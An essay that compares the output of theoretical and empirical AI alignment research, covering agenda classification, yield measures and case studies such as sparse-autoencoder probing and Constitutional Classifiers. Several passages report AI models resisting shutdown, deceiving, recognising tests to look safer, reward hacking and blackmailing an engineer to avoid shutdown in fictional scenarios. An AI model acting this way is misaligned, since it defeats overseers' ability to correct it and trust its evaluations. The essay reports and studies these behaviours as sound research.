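# Comparing the output of theoretical and empirical AI alignment research

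## What is being compared, and for what decision

AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to keep them doing it as they grow more capable. This is difficult partly because developers shape a large language model's behaviour indirectly, through a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well on some measure. They hope that the good scores carry over to situations outside training. *Learning Theory*, a page from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, lists ways this can fail: the inputs change, an adversary writes a malicious prompt, the reward signal misstates the goal, or human oversight breaks down. A model that scores well in training can then act unsafely elsewhere.

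Theoretical alignment researchers work with definitions, proofs and conceptual argument, while empirical researchers run experiments on existing models. Both groups want money and talented people, so funders and newcomers keep asking which kind of work has achieved more.

Published research priorities give a funder little help in choosing between theoretical and empirical work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and is meant to inform research funding. Its summary for policymakers is organized by type of harm, from cyberattacks to loss of control, so a funder could accept every item and still not know whether to fund theory or experiments. The general state of the field doesn't settle the choice either, since experimenters can point to what has improved and theorists to what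 is still lacking. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

### What the researchers do all day

The usual unit of comparison is the research agenda: a line of work held together by a shared aim or method, usually spanning several papers, people and organisations. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts a year of work, about 800 links, into roughly 70 of them. Some are tight programmes with a recognisable leadership, others are enormous and leaderless, and one person or paper can belong to several. (The reviewers warn that they are specialists in almost none of it and spent about two hours on each entry.)

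A theoretical agenda advances mainly by definitions, proofs and conceptual argument, and an empirical agenda mainly by experiments on trained AI models. Either kind can use some of the other's methods, but the daily work at the two extremes is different.

At the theoretical end, Altair (2025) writes in *Agent foundations* that he spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. He also searches for earlier papers on his ideas and checks his thinking with colleagues, but he has never felt the need to run an experiment. He wants to understand powerful artificial agents, which don't exist yet and which he expects to be deadly by default, and he thinks existing models don't display the phenomenon. He also believes he already has enough information about agents and only lacks an understanding of it. He looks to Alan Turing's 1936 paper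 on computation as an example, and doubts that experiments contributed anything to it.

An experimenter changes something about an existing model and measures what happens. In work on "emergent misalignment", researchers give a language model extra training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then test it on unrelated matters. According to Arb Research's review, the model may become deceptive, resist shutdown or give harmful advice, although nobody trained it to do so. Much of the effort in such a project goes into code, computing time and scoring transcripts. A surprising result can also lead to follow-up work quickly. For example, the review lists 17 papers and posts under this agenda, nearly all from a single year.

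Under Altair's essay, a commenter objects that theorists do have something to test their ideas on, since humans and current models are both somewhat agentic and the models are easy to query. The commenter sees little reason to trust a theory of agency about the first dangerous machine if it explains nothing about either. The commenter adds that the famous cases of pure mathematics finding a use are a misleading sample, because nobody hears about the rest. Another reader answers that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few conceptual successes, such as Turing machines and information theory, were very valuable. The two sides would judge the same thin record differently. If Altair is right about his subject, a lack of working tools is weak evidence that his approach has failed, but the critic would already count its lack of contact with real systems as a failure.

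Theorists know they have trouble explaining their work. *How theory can help AI safety*, a page written from within agent foundations, acknowledges that it is very hard to trace a path from papers on category theory, a highly abstract branch of mathematics, to the code that programmers at OpenAI write. It attributes part of the misunderstanding to readers looking for such a direct connection.

### Seven agendas

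Seven agendas cover most of the range.

- Agent foundations is the search for clear concepts and mathematical definitions of things like agency, optimisation and decision-making. One question from *My research agenda in agent foundations* is how to tell whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an agent.
- The learning-theoretic agenda, associated with the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, is an attempt at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and AI systems and says what it means for two of them to be aligned.
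- Work on heuristic explanations comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation. Its researchers want to make "an explanation of why this network behaves as it does" into a formal object, and to use such explanations to predict when an unfamiliar input will set off extreme behaviour.
- In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. The bet is that a true claim is easier to defend convincingly than a false one, so that a judge can get reliable answers out of debaters whom nobody trusts.
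- Training from human feedback is the workhorse of commercial AI: people say which of a model's answers they prefer, and developers train the model towards answers of that kind. Arb Research put such work under "iterative alignment".
- Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. One branch relies on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break the model's internal activity into a small number of active "features", each of which ideally matches a concept that a person can recognise.
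- Researchers in AI control assume that a model is misaligned and is trying to get around its safeguards. They look for procedures that would still let a developer get useful work out of it and prevent sabotage.

These agendas also differ in their target case, meaning how hard each assumes alignment to be. Arb Research use a scale from the researcher Richard Ngo. In the average case, things go fairly well. For example, a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning, and deception doesn't come easily to it. In the worst case, models seek power, deceive from the start and pass hidden messages. The pessimistic case lies between these two. The reviewers assign sparse autoencoders to the average case, and heuristic explanations, debate and control to the worst case. Control is heavily experimental, so agendas that target the worst case aren't always theoretical.

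### Three questions in one

Judging which side has done better requires two more terms. Output is anything a comparison counts as a result, such as a paper, technique, concept or negative finding. Yield is the value of an agenda's output relative to the money, people and computing power spent on it.

People who ask whether theory or experiment "has produced more" may have one of three questions in mind, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to all three. They may want to know which kind of work has had the higher yield so far. If they have a grant to give, they may want to know where the money would do the most good. If they doubt AI risk itself, they may want to know whether a poor research record counts against the view of the danger that motivated the work.

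An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose that over ten years a theoretical agenda has used 30 person-years and produced 3 units of output, on a scale of the evaluator's choosing, while an empirical agenda has used 1,000 person-years and produced 200 units. The theoretical agenda produced 0.1 units per person-year and the empirical agenda produced 0.2, so on the past record the empirical agenda was twice as productive.

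Now a funder has enough money for one more year of one person's work. Companies already staff the obvious experiments, so an extra experimenter would add perhaps 0.05. The theorists have a well-posed problem that nobody has time for, and an extra theorist would add 0.08. The grant should go to theory, despite its worse record. With other numbers, experiments could be the better choice. The average value of past work doesn't determine the value of the next piece, since an agenda with a strong record may have used up its good ideas.

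Suppose theorists spent years trying to prove that a certain kind of agent keeps its goals when it rewrites itself, and failed. Their failure makes the danger less likely only to the extent that failure was more likely if the danger isn't real. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the danger is real after the failure equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of failing if the danger is real and divided by the probability of failing if it isn't. If the theorists had a 0.8 probability of failing on a real and difficult problem, and 0.9 on a confused non-problem, someone who started at 50 per cent should move to about 47. The failure is stronger evidence about whether proof is a good way to attack the problem than about whether the problem exists.

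Evidence can still change a view of risk, though, and some of the most informative evidence may come from outside the agenda that the view inspired. The commenter under Altair's essay asks how far the AI systems that matter behave like agents, and experiments can help answer that. Casper and Mindermann report that behaviour which undermines human control has become a major practical obstacle to safety testing, and they treat it as an early warning of systems escaping control altogether. This should make anyone more confident in the worry behind agent foundations. But it doesn't count as output from agent foundations, and it somewhat weakens Altair's claim that he can learn nothing from present models, unless he thinks this behaviour is different from the agency he studies.

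### The quantity a full comparison needs

For past yield, at least, it is possible to write down what a complete answer would contain. Fix a period of time. List the agenda's outputs in that period, multiply the value of each by the share of the credit that belongs to the agenda, add up the products, and divide by the resources spent:

$$\text{yield} = \frac{v_1 c_1 + v_2 c_2 + \dots + v_n c_n}{R}$$

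Here *v* is the value of an output, *c* is the agenda's share of the credit for it (between 0 and 1), *n* is the number of outputs in the period and *R* is the resources. To compare theory with experiment, an evaluator computes this for the agendas on each side. The evaluator first has to decide which agendas belong on which side, then what counts as an output and how much it is worth, what to include in the resources, how long to wait for results, and how to split the credit. Counting papers, as some of the few existing tallies roughly do, amounts to setting every *v* and every *c* to 1.

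The sorting causes trouble straight away, because researchers on debate prove theorems about it and also run debates with real models.

The value of alignment research depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. A training technique might be worth 10 units if alignment is of average difficulty and nothing in the worst case, while a theorem might be worth nothing in the average case and 30 units in the worst. An evaluator who gives the worst case a 20 per cent probability should value the technique at 8 and the theorem at 6. At 30 per cent, the values are 7 and 9, so the theorem is worth more. Two careful people can therefore agree about every paper in the field and still rank the agendas differently, because they disagree about how hard alignment will be.

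Some useful techniques also go unused. Casper and Mindermann say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A comparison of research output therefore depends partly on whether an unused method counts at its potential value or at zero. The researchers who invented it may have had no say in whether companies adopted it.

The resources behind each agenda are very uncertain. Arb Research estimates staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee. It gives 3 for the learning-theoretic agenda and more than 500 for iterative alignment, so comparing their total output would mostly measure their size. Its estimate for AI control runs from 5 to 50, and that range alone makes the agenda's output per FTE uncertain by a factor of ten, even if everyone agreed on the value of its results.

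The period matters because spending and results come at different times. In a twelve-month window, a proof finished this year counts as this year's output even if its author spent the previous five years on it, and any later use of it by others isn't counted.

Credit may be the most contentious term, and in 2022 researchers argued openly over how much of it theory deserves. When one side is much smaller, moving a small share of the credit can change which side has the higher yield. In the invented example above, the theorists had 3 units from 30 person-years, a yield of 0.1, and the experimenters had 200 units from 1,000, a yield of 0.2. Suppose the evaluator decides that the experimenters took a key concept from the theorists, and gives the theorists 2 per cent of the credit for the experimental results. The theorists now have 7 units and a yield of 0.23, which is higher than the experimenters'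 yield of just under 0.2 from their remaining 196 units.

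## Sorting the work into theoretical and empirical

To measure the output of theoretical and empirical research separately, an evaluator must first classify each piece of research as one or the other. The four obvious criteria are the researchers' method, their target case, their motivation, and the organisation they work for. A paper's classification often depends on which one is used.

### Method and target case

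Sorting by method directly follows the definitions of theoretical and empirical agendas. It suits a funder choosing between hiring mathematicians and engineers. But people who catalogue the field rarely use just these two categories.

Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) contains a table with three rows, and its columns are the three target cases. The rows are for engineers, who try to make things work; "behaviourist" scientists, who study what a model does without reference to its internal processes; and "cognitivist" scientists, who study those processes. Ngo borrows the last two terms from the history of psychology. The table has no row for theory, so agent foundations, which is almost all argument, is in the cognitivist row. Mechanistic interpretability is in the same row, though it consists almost entirely of experiments in which researchers take trained networks apart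 to find out what they compute.

Arb Research borrowed Ngo's scheme for its 2025 review and has a fourth approach, "maths/philosophy", for work that provides concepts for the other three. The reviewers also group the agendas under broad headings, one of which is "Theory". Here is how they place eight agendas:

| Agenda | Heading | Approach | Target case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Black-box safety | engineering / behavioural | worst |
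| Debate | Make AI solve it | engineering / cognitive | worst |
| Sparse autoencoders | White-box safety | engineering / cognitive | average |
| Emergent misalignment | Black-box safety | behaviourist science | pessimistic |
| Extracting latent knowledge | White-box safety | cognitivist science | worst |
| Tiling agents | Theory | cognitivist science | worst |
| Heuristic explanations | Theory | cognitive / maths/philosophy | worst |
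| High-actuation spaces | Theory | maths/philosophy | pessimistic |

As control and debate show, worst-case work needn't be theoretical. Some very abstract work also falls outside the worst case. Researchers on high-actuation spaces use category theory to describe an AI's goals independently of the hardware it runs on, and the reviewers place this work in the pessimistic case only. An evaluator who used "worst-case" to mean "theoretical" would count the control experiments as theory and leave out high-actuation spaces.

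Engineering work doesn't always target the worst case either. Safeguards include filters that block harmful requests while a model is in use. Like control, they add protection around a model that may be unsafe, but the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety classifies them as engineering for the average case in its entry *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)*.

Even under the method rule, research on tiling agents, which studies how an AI system could modify itself and keep its goals, can be classified in two ways. The reviewers list it under "Theory" but label its approach cognitivist science, the same label they give to experiments on hidden knowledge in models. An evaluator who counted only "maths/philosophy" as theory would exclude it.

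The labels are also judgement calls. The reviewers describe theirs as best guesses, and Ngo calls the exact placement of each subfield "inherently subjective". They use nearly the same scheme but place some work differently. Ngo puts scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes debate, in the pessimistic case, while the reviewers put debate in the worst case. He also puts mechanistic interpretability in the pessimistic case, while they put its most ambitious branch, reverse engineering, in the worst case. A ranking that depends on a single label isn't very reliable when informed classifiers can differ by a column.

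Mathematical precision wouldn't separate theoretical work from empirical work, as examples from a commenter under Ngo's post show. The commenter proposes "precise versus vague" as an extra axis. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to measurements of how models improve with size, are precise but don't explain the mechanism. Some of the conceptual work of Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, aims at methods that never fail but isn't yet precise.

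A funder who is confident that alignment is very hard can still use target case to find the work that would matter if they are right. Both theorists and experimenters do such work.

### Motivation and organisation

Work that uses empirical methods counts as theoretical when sorted by motivation if the researchers wanted a theory from it. In what Arb Research call model psychopathology, for example, researchers collect odd behaviour in language models, such as the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A. They hope these oddities will help explain how models generalise, much as studies of brain disorders helped cognitive science.

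Work on asymptotic guarantees uses theoretical methods for a practical purpose. Researchers try to prove that a safety procedure would work if it had unlimited data, training time and network capacity, so that a developer can make a stronger argument that a particular system is safe.

Motivation also affects which papers enter the comparison. The reviewers define AI safety as technical work *intended* to prevent future systems from having large unintended negative effects. Their list for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, includes papers by cryptographers on hidden backdoors in neural networks. An evaluator who sorts only by method can put a cryptographic proof under theory, but one who considers motivation has to find out whether the cryptographers had alignment in mind, and might have to drop the paper if they didn't.

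Ngo argues that sorting research by its effects instead of its intentions fails because effects are hard to foresee and researchers disagree about which ones are good. Training from human feedback made language models more obedient and more capable of carrying out tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most associated with agent foundations, kept work secret because it thought its own theory might speed up AI development. Motives are easier to establish, since people usually state them, although researchers who need a grant or a conference slot have reasons to state them selectively.

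Work can be sorted by organisation, which is the easiest thing to look up, and budgets and staff numbers are also reported by organisation. This works well enough for some groups. *My overview of the AI alignment landscape* describes MIRI as mostly doing "deconfusion", which means replacing muddled concepts with clearer ones, so an evaluator could classify the whole institute as theoretical. The same overview describes the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley as doing many different things, so no single label would fit it.

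Large organisations are even harder to classify. Google DeepMind's safety staff include interpretability researchers and a working group on causal incentives. The UK AI Security Institute has people working on asymptotic guarantees and others who test whether models can copy themselves to new machines. An evaluator who labels either organisation empirical will wrongly count its theorists' results and salaries as empirical.

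### One paper on three lists

The UK institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, can be classified differently depending on the sorting rule. It sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, for a system trained through debate. Sorted by method, the paper is theoretical because it proceeds by conceptual argument. Sorted by target case, it belongs with debate research in the worst-case group, alongside the experiments on control. Its purpose is practical, and sorting by employer doesn't settle the matter because the institute does both kinds of work.

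Arb Research list the paper three times, under asymptotic guarantees, under debate, and under a black-box agenda for using existing AI models to align further ones. Only the first falls under the heading "Theory". The reviewers allow repeats on purpose, because they want a map of the field in which a reader interested in any of the three agendas should find the paper, but the repeats are a problem for a comparison of output.

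Theoretical agendas tend to be small, so classifying a single paper differently affects their output counts more. Asymptotic guarantees, for example, has four listed outputs. If an evaluator assigns one of these papers to debate instead, the agenda's count falls by a quarter, although the amount of research is unchanged. Taking the same paper off the black-box list would reduce that list from 12 to 11, or by about 8 per cent.

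Another of the four outputs under asymptotic guarantees, Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, also appears under an agenda on supervising AIs that improve other AIs. Without that paper and the safety case, asymptotic guarantees has two outputs, one of which is the UK institute's research agenda, a plan for future work. Debate overlaps more, with at least four of its six outputs also on the black-box list. The three lists that include the safety case have 22 entries in total but at most 17 distinct works.

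The evaluator could instead split a paper equally among the lists that contain it. The safety case would then count as a third of an output in each of its three agendas, and Irving's paper as half an output in each of its two, so asymptotic guarantees would have about 2.8 outputs. This stops the double counting, but equal shares are a convention, and nearly all of a paper's content might belong to one agenda.

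### Why the categories drift

The categories also change from year to year. In 2024 the review's main division was between "control" and "understanding". In 2025 the reviewers replaced it with "black-box" and "white-box". Black-box work treats a model from the outside, while white-box work looks at its internal activity. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity to catch misbehaviour would fit under "control" in the old scheme and "white-box" in the new one. Neither scheme separates theory from experiment, so anyone who wants that division has to add it themselves.

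The reviewers also split and merged many agendas, and say they now group work less by charismatic leaders and more by type of solution. They describe the taxonomy as specific to its year. A rise or fall in "theory" between the two editions could therefore come entirely from the reclassification. Measuring a trend would require sorting both years' papers again under one rule.

Other classifications divide the work differently. The *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* groups agent foundations with formal verification and the automatic writing of programs from specifications. Under that scheme, a broad definition of theory would include a good deal of software engineering. The 2026 Singapore Consensus organises its research priorities by task, such as assessing risks, specifying what a system should do, building it and verifying that it works as specified, and both theorists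 and experimenters can contribute to any of these.

Drift of this sort could favour either side, but there is also a more systematic bias against theory. When experimenters test a theoretical idea and it works, people tend to classify the result, and later the whole topic, as empirical. Ideas that nobody has managed to test are still classified as theoretical.

Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its ordinary answers are false, looks like an example. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center posed it as a theoretical problem in 2021. Experimenters have since worked on it with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read something off a model's internal activity, such as whether it is being deceptive. Arb Research lists the topic under "White-box safety". Its entry names Christiano among the people, but the nine outputs include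 a software package, a study on predicting from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly, and several attempts to detect deception. Arb lists heuristic explanations, the centre's own continuing work, under "Theory" with a cross-reference to latent knowledge.

An evaluator who counts only the work listed under "Theory" would therefore miss the experiments that followed from the problem. Calling the probes a theoretical success would still be too strong, because experimenters were training probes on neural networks before 2021 and might have looked for deception anyway. A probe that works on present models also doesn't settle the original question, which was about the worst case. The example supports the claim that a topic can move from the theoretical column to the empirical one once people experiment on it, but it doesn't show how much of the value came from the theory.

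Research on shutdown is similarly split. Theorists argued that an agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. The reviewers list *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, an experimental paper, under red-teaming and miscellaneous evaluations. They list theoretical proposals for corrigibility under "Theory", along with a post on serious flaws in one of them. Researchers dispute whether the experiments confirm the theory, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind have examined whether ambiguous instructions explain the models' resistance instead.

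A made-up example shows how large the bias could be. Theorists propose ten ideas, and experimenters later confirm three of them. Experimenters also run twenty other projects, of which ten succeed. Sorting by where the ideas came from gives theory a success rate of 30 per cent and experiment 50 per cent. Counting the three confirmed ideas as experimental instead leaves theory with no successes out of seven and gives experiment 13 out of 23, or 57 per cent, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 57.

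To prevent this, the evaluator can permanently label each idea as theoretical or empirical when it first appears. But theorists would then get full credit for a result that experimenters spent years producing, unless the evaluator also divides the credit.

### Whether the division is too blurred to use

Much of the work mixes proof with experiment, classifiers disagree, and topics move between the two categories, so one could fairly object that sorting it this way is hopeless. Asking who has made progress on a given problem might be more sensible. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* index sorts agendas under 13 problems. The problem of goals that generalise wrongly to new situations has 29 agendas, including both agent foundations and the experiments on emergent misalignment. This sorting also has plenty of overlap, with 128 entries for about 70 agendas.

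Sorting work by problem lets an evaluator compare a proof and an experiment that are meant to help with the same thing, which is fairer than comparing two whole fields. But it doesn't help a funder who has to choose between a mathematician and an engineer, even if the boundary between theoretical and empirical work is blurred.

A practical way to handle borderline work is to report the result under two or more sortings and check whether the ranking changes. Suppose clearly theoretical work has produced 12 units of output from 20 person-years, clearly experimental work 90 units from 120, and borderline work 15 units from 10. If the borderline work is counted as theoretical, theory yields 0.9 units per person-year and experiment 0.75. If it is counted as experimental, theory yields 0.6 and experiment about 0.81. The ranking therefore depends on how the borderline work is sorted, and a funder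 might do best to support more of that work, since its own yield is 1.5.

If clearly theoretical work had produced 20 units instead of 12, theory would rank ahead under both ways of sorting the work, at about 1.17 against 0.75 or 1.0 against 0.81. The unclear boundary between the categories would then affect only the size of the gap.

The check depends on which sortings are compared. An evaluator who tries several and publishes the two that agree has shown very little, so it is better to choose the sortings before adding up the results. They should also differ in their likely errors. Two sortings based on the headings in current catalogues would both miss theoretical ideas that have since become experimental topics, so their agreement wouldn't show that those ideas had been sorted correctly. At least one sorting should classify work by where its idea began.

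## Choosing what counts as an output

Two evaluators who agree on which work is theoretical and which is empirical can still disagree about which has produced more, because one may count only working methods while the other also counts ideas, warnings and trained researchers. The narrowest unit is the usable technique, a method that someone can apply to a real model and that does a safety task better than simple alternatives. It is the easiest unit to check, and it favors empirical research over theoretical research.

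### Five tests for a usable technique

"Usable" can mean several things, so an evaluator should say what standard a method has to meet. The tests below are ordered roughly from lenient to strict.

1. The researchers have described the method in enough detail for a stranger to repeat it.
2. Another group has replicated the result, preferably on a different model.
3. The method beats a simple baseline, such as a reworded prompt or a basic classifier, after someone has made a real effort to get the baseline working.
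4. A developer has adopted the method for a model that it releases.
5. The method changed a decision, for example about what to train on or whether to release.

A method can pass a later test without passing an earlier one. For example, developers sometimes adopt methods that outsiders without access to the model can't replicate. The last two tests also depend on how companies behave, so someone judging the quality of research could reasonably stop at the third, but judging its effect on the world requires all five.

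### What developers say they use

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic built to stop people from getting dangerous help from its Claude models. The first version, from 2025, increased computation by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic, which limited its practical use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that refuses 0.05 per cent. In the new system, a lightweight probe reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic estimates that this increases computation by about 1 per cent.

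Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system. None of their attacks got answers to all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give, though some may have got some of the answers. The new system also outperforms a serious predecessor, and Anthropic had at least run it on real traffic.

Anthropic has also changed how it trains Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe three parts of the training. The first is documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, together with stories about AIs that act admirably. The second is transcripts with careful answers to difficult ethical questions. The third is a wide range of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward the model for behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues say these methods, along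 with more ordinary improvements to data and rewards, have made Claude models substantially better aligned since Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic made many of the changes together, so comparing its released models can't show how much each one contributed.

At least one developer has used an interpretability technique in a pre-release audit. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the measured rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at detecting when it was being tested. Researchers at Anthropic compared its internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this awareness, then subtracted that direction while the model ran, a technique called steering. The rate rose to about 8 per cent, so the original result had made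 the model look safer than it was.

The evidence of adoption is weaker for inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, proposed the technique for cases where training accidentally rewards bad behaviour. Trainers explicitly ask the model to misbehave during training, and it then behaves better without the request. Other researchers studied the idea at about the same time and reported that it can prevent emergent misalignment and reduce reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). This is some evidence of replication, although the research groups overlap. Anthropic warns that good prompts may be hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. Arb Research list most of the industry as funding the work, but a company can fund a technique without using it on the models it sells.

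Outsiders have particular trouble applying the last test, whether a method changed a decision. Anthropic says in its system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.5 that testing informed its decision to release the model under the AI Safety Level 3 Standard, a set of precautions. Anthropic (2026) later concluded from tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that catastrophic risks from releasing it remained low with current mitigations. Tests that favour a release may have been capable of stopping it, but readers can't tell without knowing which results would have led the company to act differently.

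All these techniques came from experiments on models, so empirical agendas are clearly ahead if only usable techniques count. But particular methods account for that lead, and researchers can work on an experimental agenda for years without producing a method that beats a simple baseline.

### The case of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against, so researchers judged an autoencoder largely by how well it reconstructed the original activity from a few features. It was unclear what a better score meant for safety.

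In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team tried the method on the practical task of recognising prompts from users with harmful intentions, including prompts unlike any in the classifier's training data. They expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

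The team used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 unfamiliar ones for the final test. They made the task harder by wrapping some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get past a model's refusals. They also included innocent prompts that looked harmful, such as some that asked only how many words a text contained. The test prompts used different jailbreaks and innocent requests from those in the training set.

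The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's raw internal activity. The team scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on new prompts of the familiar kind and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar kind.

Classifiers that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Those that used around 20 features could, and they also worked on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Extra training on chat data improved the autoencoders but closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activity did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the raw activity,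 by 0.04 to 0.05, which suggests that the autoencoders were discarding relevant information.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. One autoencoder feature responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from a correction that the autoencoder had prompted. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could uncover such flaws about as well.

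The reason for the failure is still unclear. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts that the model uses, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would perform poorly. Or the autoencoders may have learned the relevant concepts badly, which better training could fix. Smith and colleagues suspect that both explanations are partly right.

Other evidence supported this conclusion. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same team as the study of simple baselines, reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared when the team looked hard for a strong baseline. The team had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the baselines. In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported an artificial test in which the true features were known. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to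 9 per cent of the true features. A good reconstruction score therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found the features researchers are looking for.

Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. Their own experiment alone wouldn't have changed their priorities, but other researchers had also got poor results when they used autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things, and the few successes tended to involve unusual or contrived tasks. The team still expected the method to be useful in some situations.

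By the end of 2025 the team had turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes this as a move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Researchers now start with a safety goal and choose a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only if the simple ones fail. Google DeepMind says it would have made much faster progress on autoencoders if it had measured that progress with proxy tasks. It also notes that in the audit of Sonnet 4.5, autoencoders did no better than the steering vector from one pair of prompts.

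Autoencoder research in 2024 would look productive if measured by new designs or better reconstruction scores, but much less productive if measured by how many methods beat a simple alternative at a safety task. Autoencoders have done better at discovering things researchers weren't looking for, such as a hidden goal trained into a model.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the new standard because interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model and are then judged against methods that skip it. It argues that this selects for work that scores well rather than work that produces understanding. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from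 incremental work. The baseline test is fair when a method's supporters recommend it for a present task. An evaluator who values understanding for its own sake has to count it separately.

### Concepts, negative results, tests and people

If broader units such as concepts count as outputs, anyone can say their essay produced one, and no theoretical agenda could be called unproductive. A reasonable rule is to count a concept only if someone can name what people did differently because of it.

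Evaluation awareness, the idea that a model may recognise a test and behave better in it, counts as an output under this rule. Anthropic's researchers used it to explain Sonnet 4.5's perfect score and repeated the tests with the awareness suppressed. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training predated the publication of the main test scenario, so the models couldn't have read about it. Both groups would have had much less reason to take these precautions without the concept.

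Giving new names to old problems can easily inflate a count of concepts, as can treating a citation as evidence of influence. The person who proposed a concept can usually think of some later project that resembles it, so the best evidence of influence comes from people who changed their work because of the concept, ideally in something they wrote at the time. Even this evidence only establishes that the concept mattered. Judging the quality of conceptual work takes expertise that a simple rule can't replace.

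Negative results should be treated similarly. The autoencoder study counts as an output because it contributed to a team's decision to move people to other work. Its value is roughly the value of that other work minus what those people would have learned by continuing. If it saved ten people a year each on a project with no remaining prospects, it gave the team ten person-years, but it did harm if the project was about to succeed.

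Researchers can inflate the number of negative results by testing methods that nobody expected to work, or by implementing good ones badly. Smith and colleagues guarded against bad implementation by trying several ways of training their autoencoders. An impossibility proof can be stronger than a failed experiment because it rules out a whole class of methods, including versions that nobody has tried. But a theorist can produce any number of these proofs by assuming conditions that no real system would meet. An evaluator should count a proof only if they can identify people who were using or considering such a method and stopped.

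A test can be valuable because it changes how a developer trains its models. When Anthropic assessed alignment during the training of Claude 4, one problem it found was agentic misalignment, in which models in fictional scenarios sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Kutasov and colleagues, nearly all of the relevant safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. Adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to these training environments substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools were no help with the user's request.

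The same work shows how a test can give an inflated result. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations very like the test, and the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3 per cent. About 85 million tokens (fragments of words) of such data reduced it to roughly 1 per cent. The team got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas. That model also did better on a broader assessment, whereas training directly on test-like situations risked hiding the problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on test-like situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5.

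Having many tests doesn't guarantee good coverage. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits.

Researchers also build model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to misbehave so that they know what a detection method ought to find. In one such project, some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it, which was a real test of methods for examining models. But researchers can create as many misbehaving models as they can afford to train, and each one mainly shows that the behaviour is possible, not that it would arise by accident. A model organism deserves credit for the methods that people tested, improved or abandoned because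 of it.

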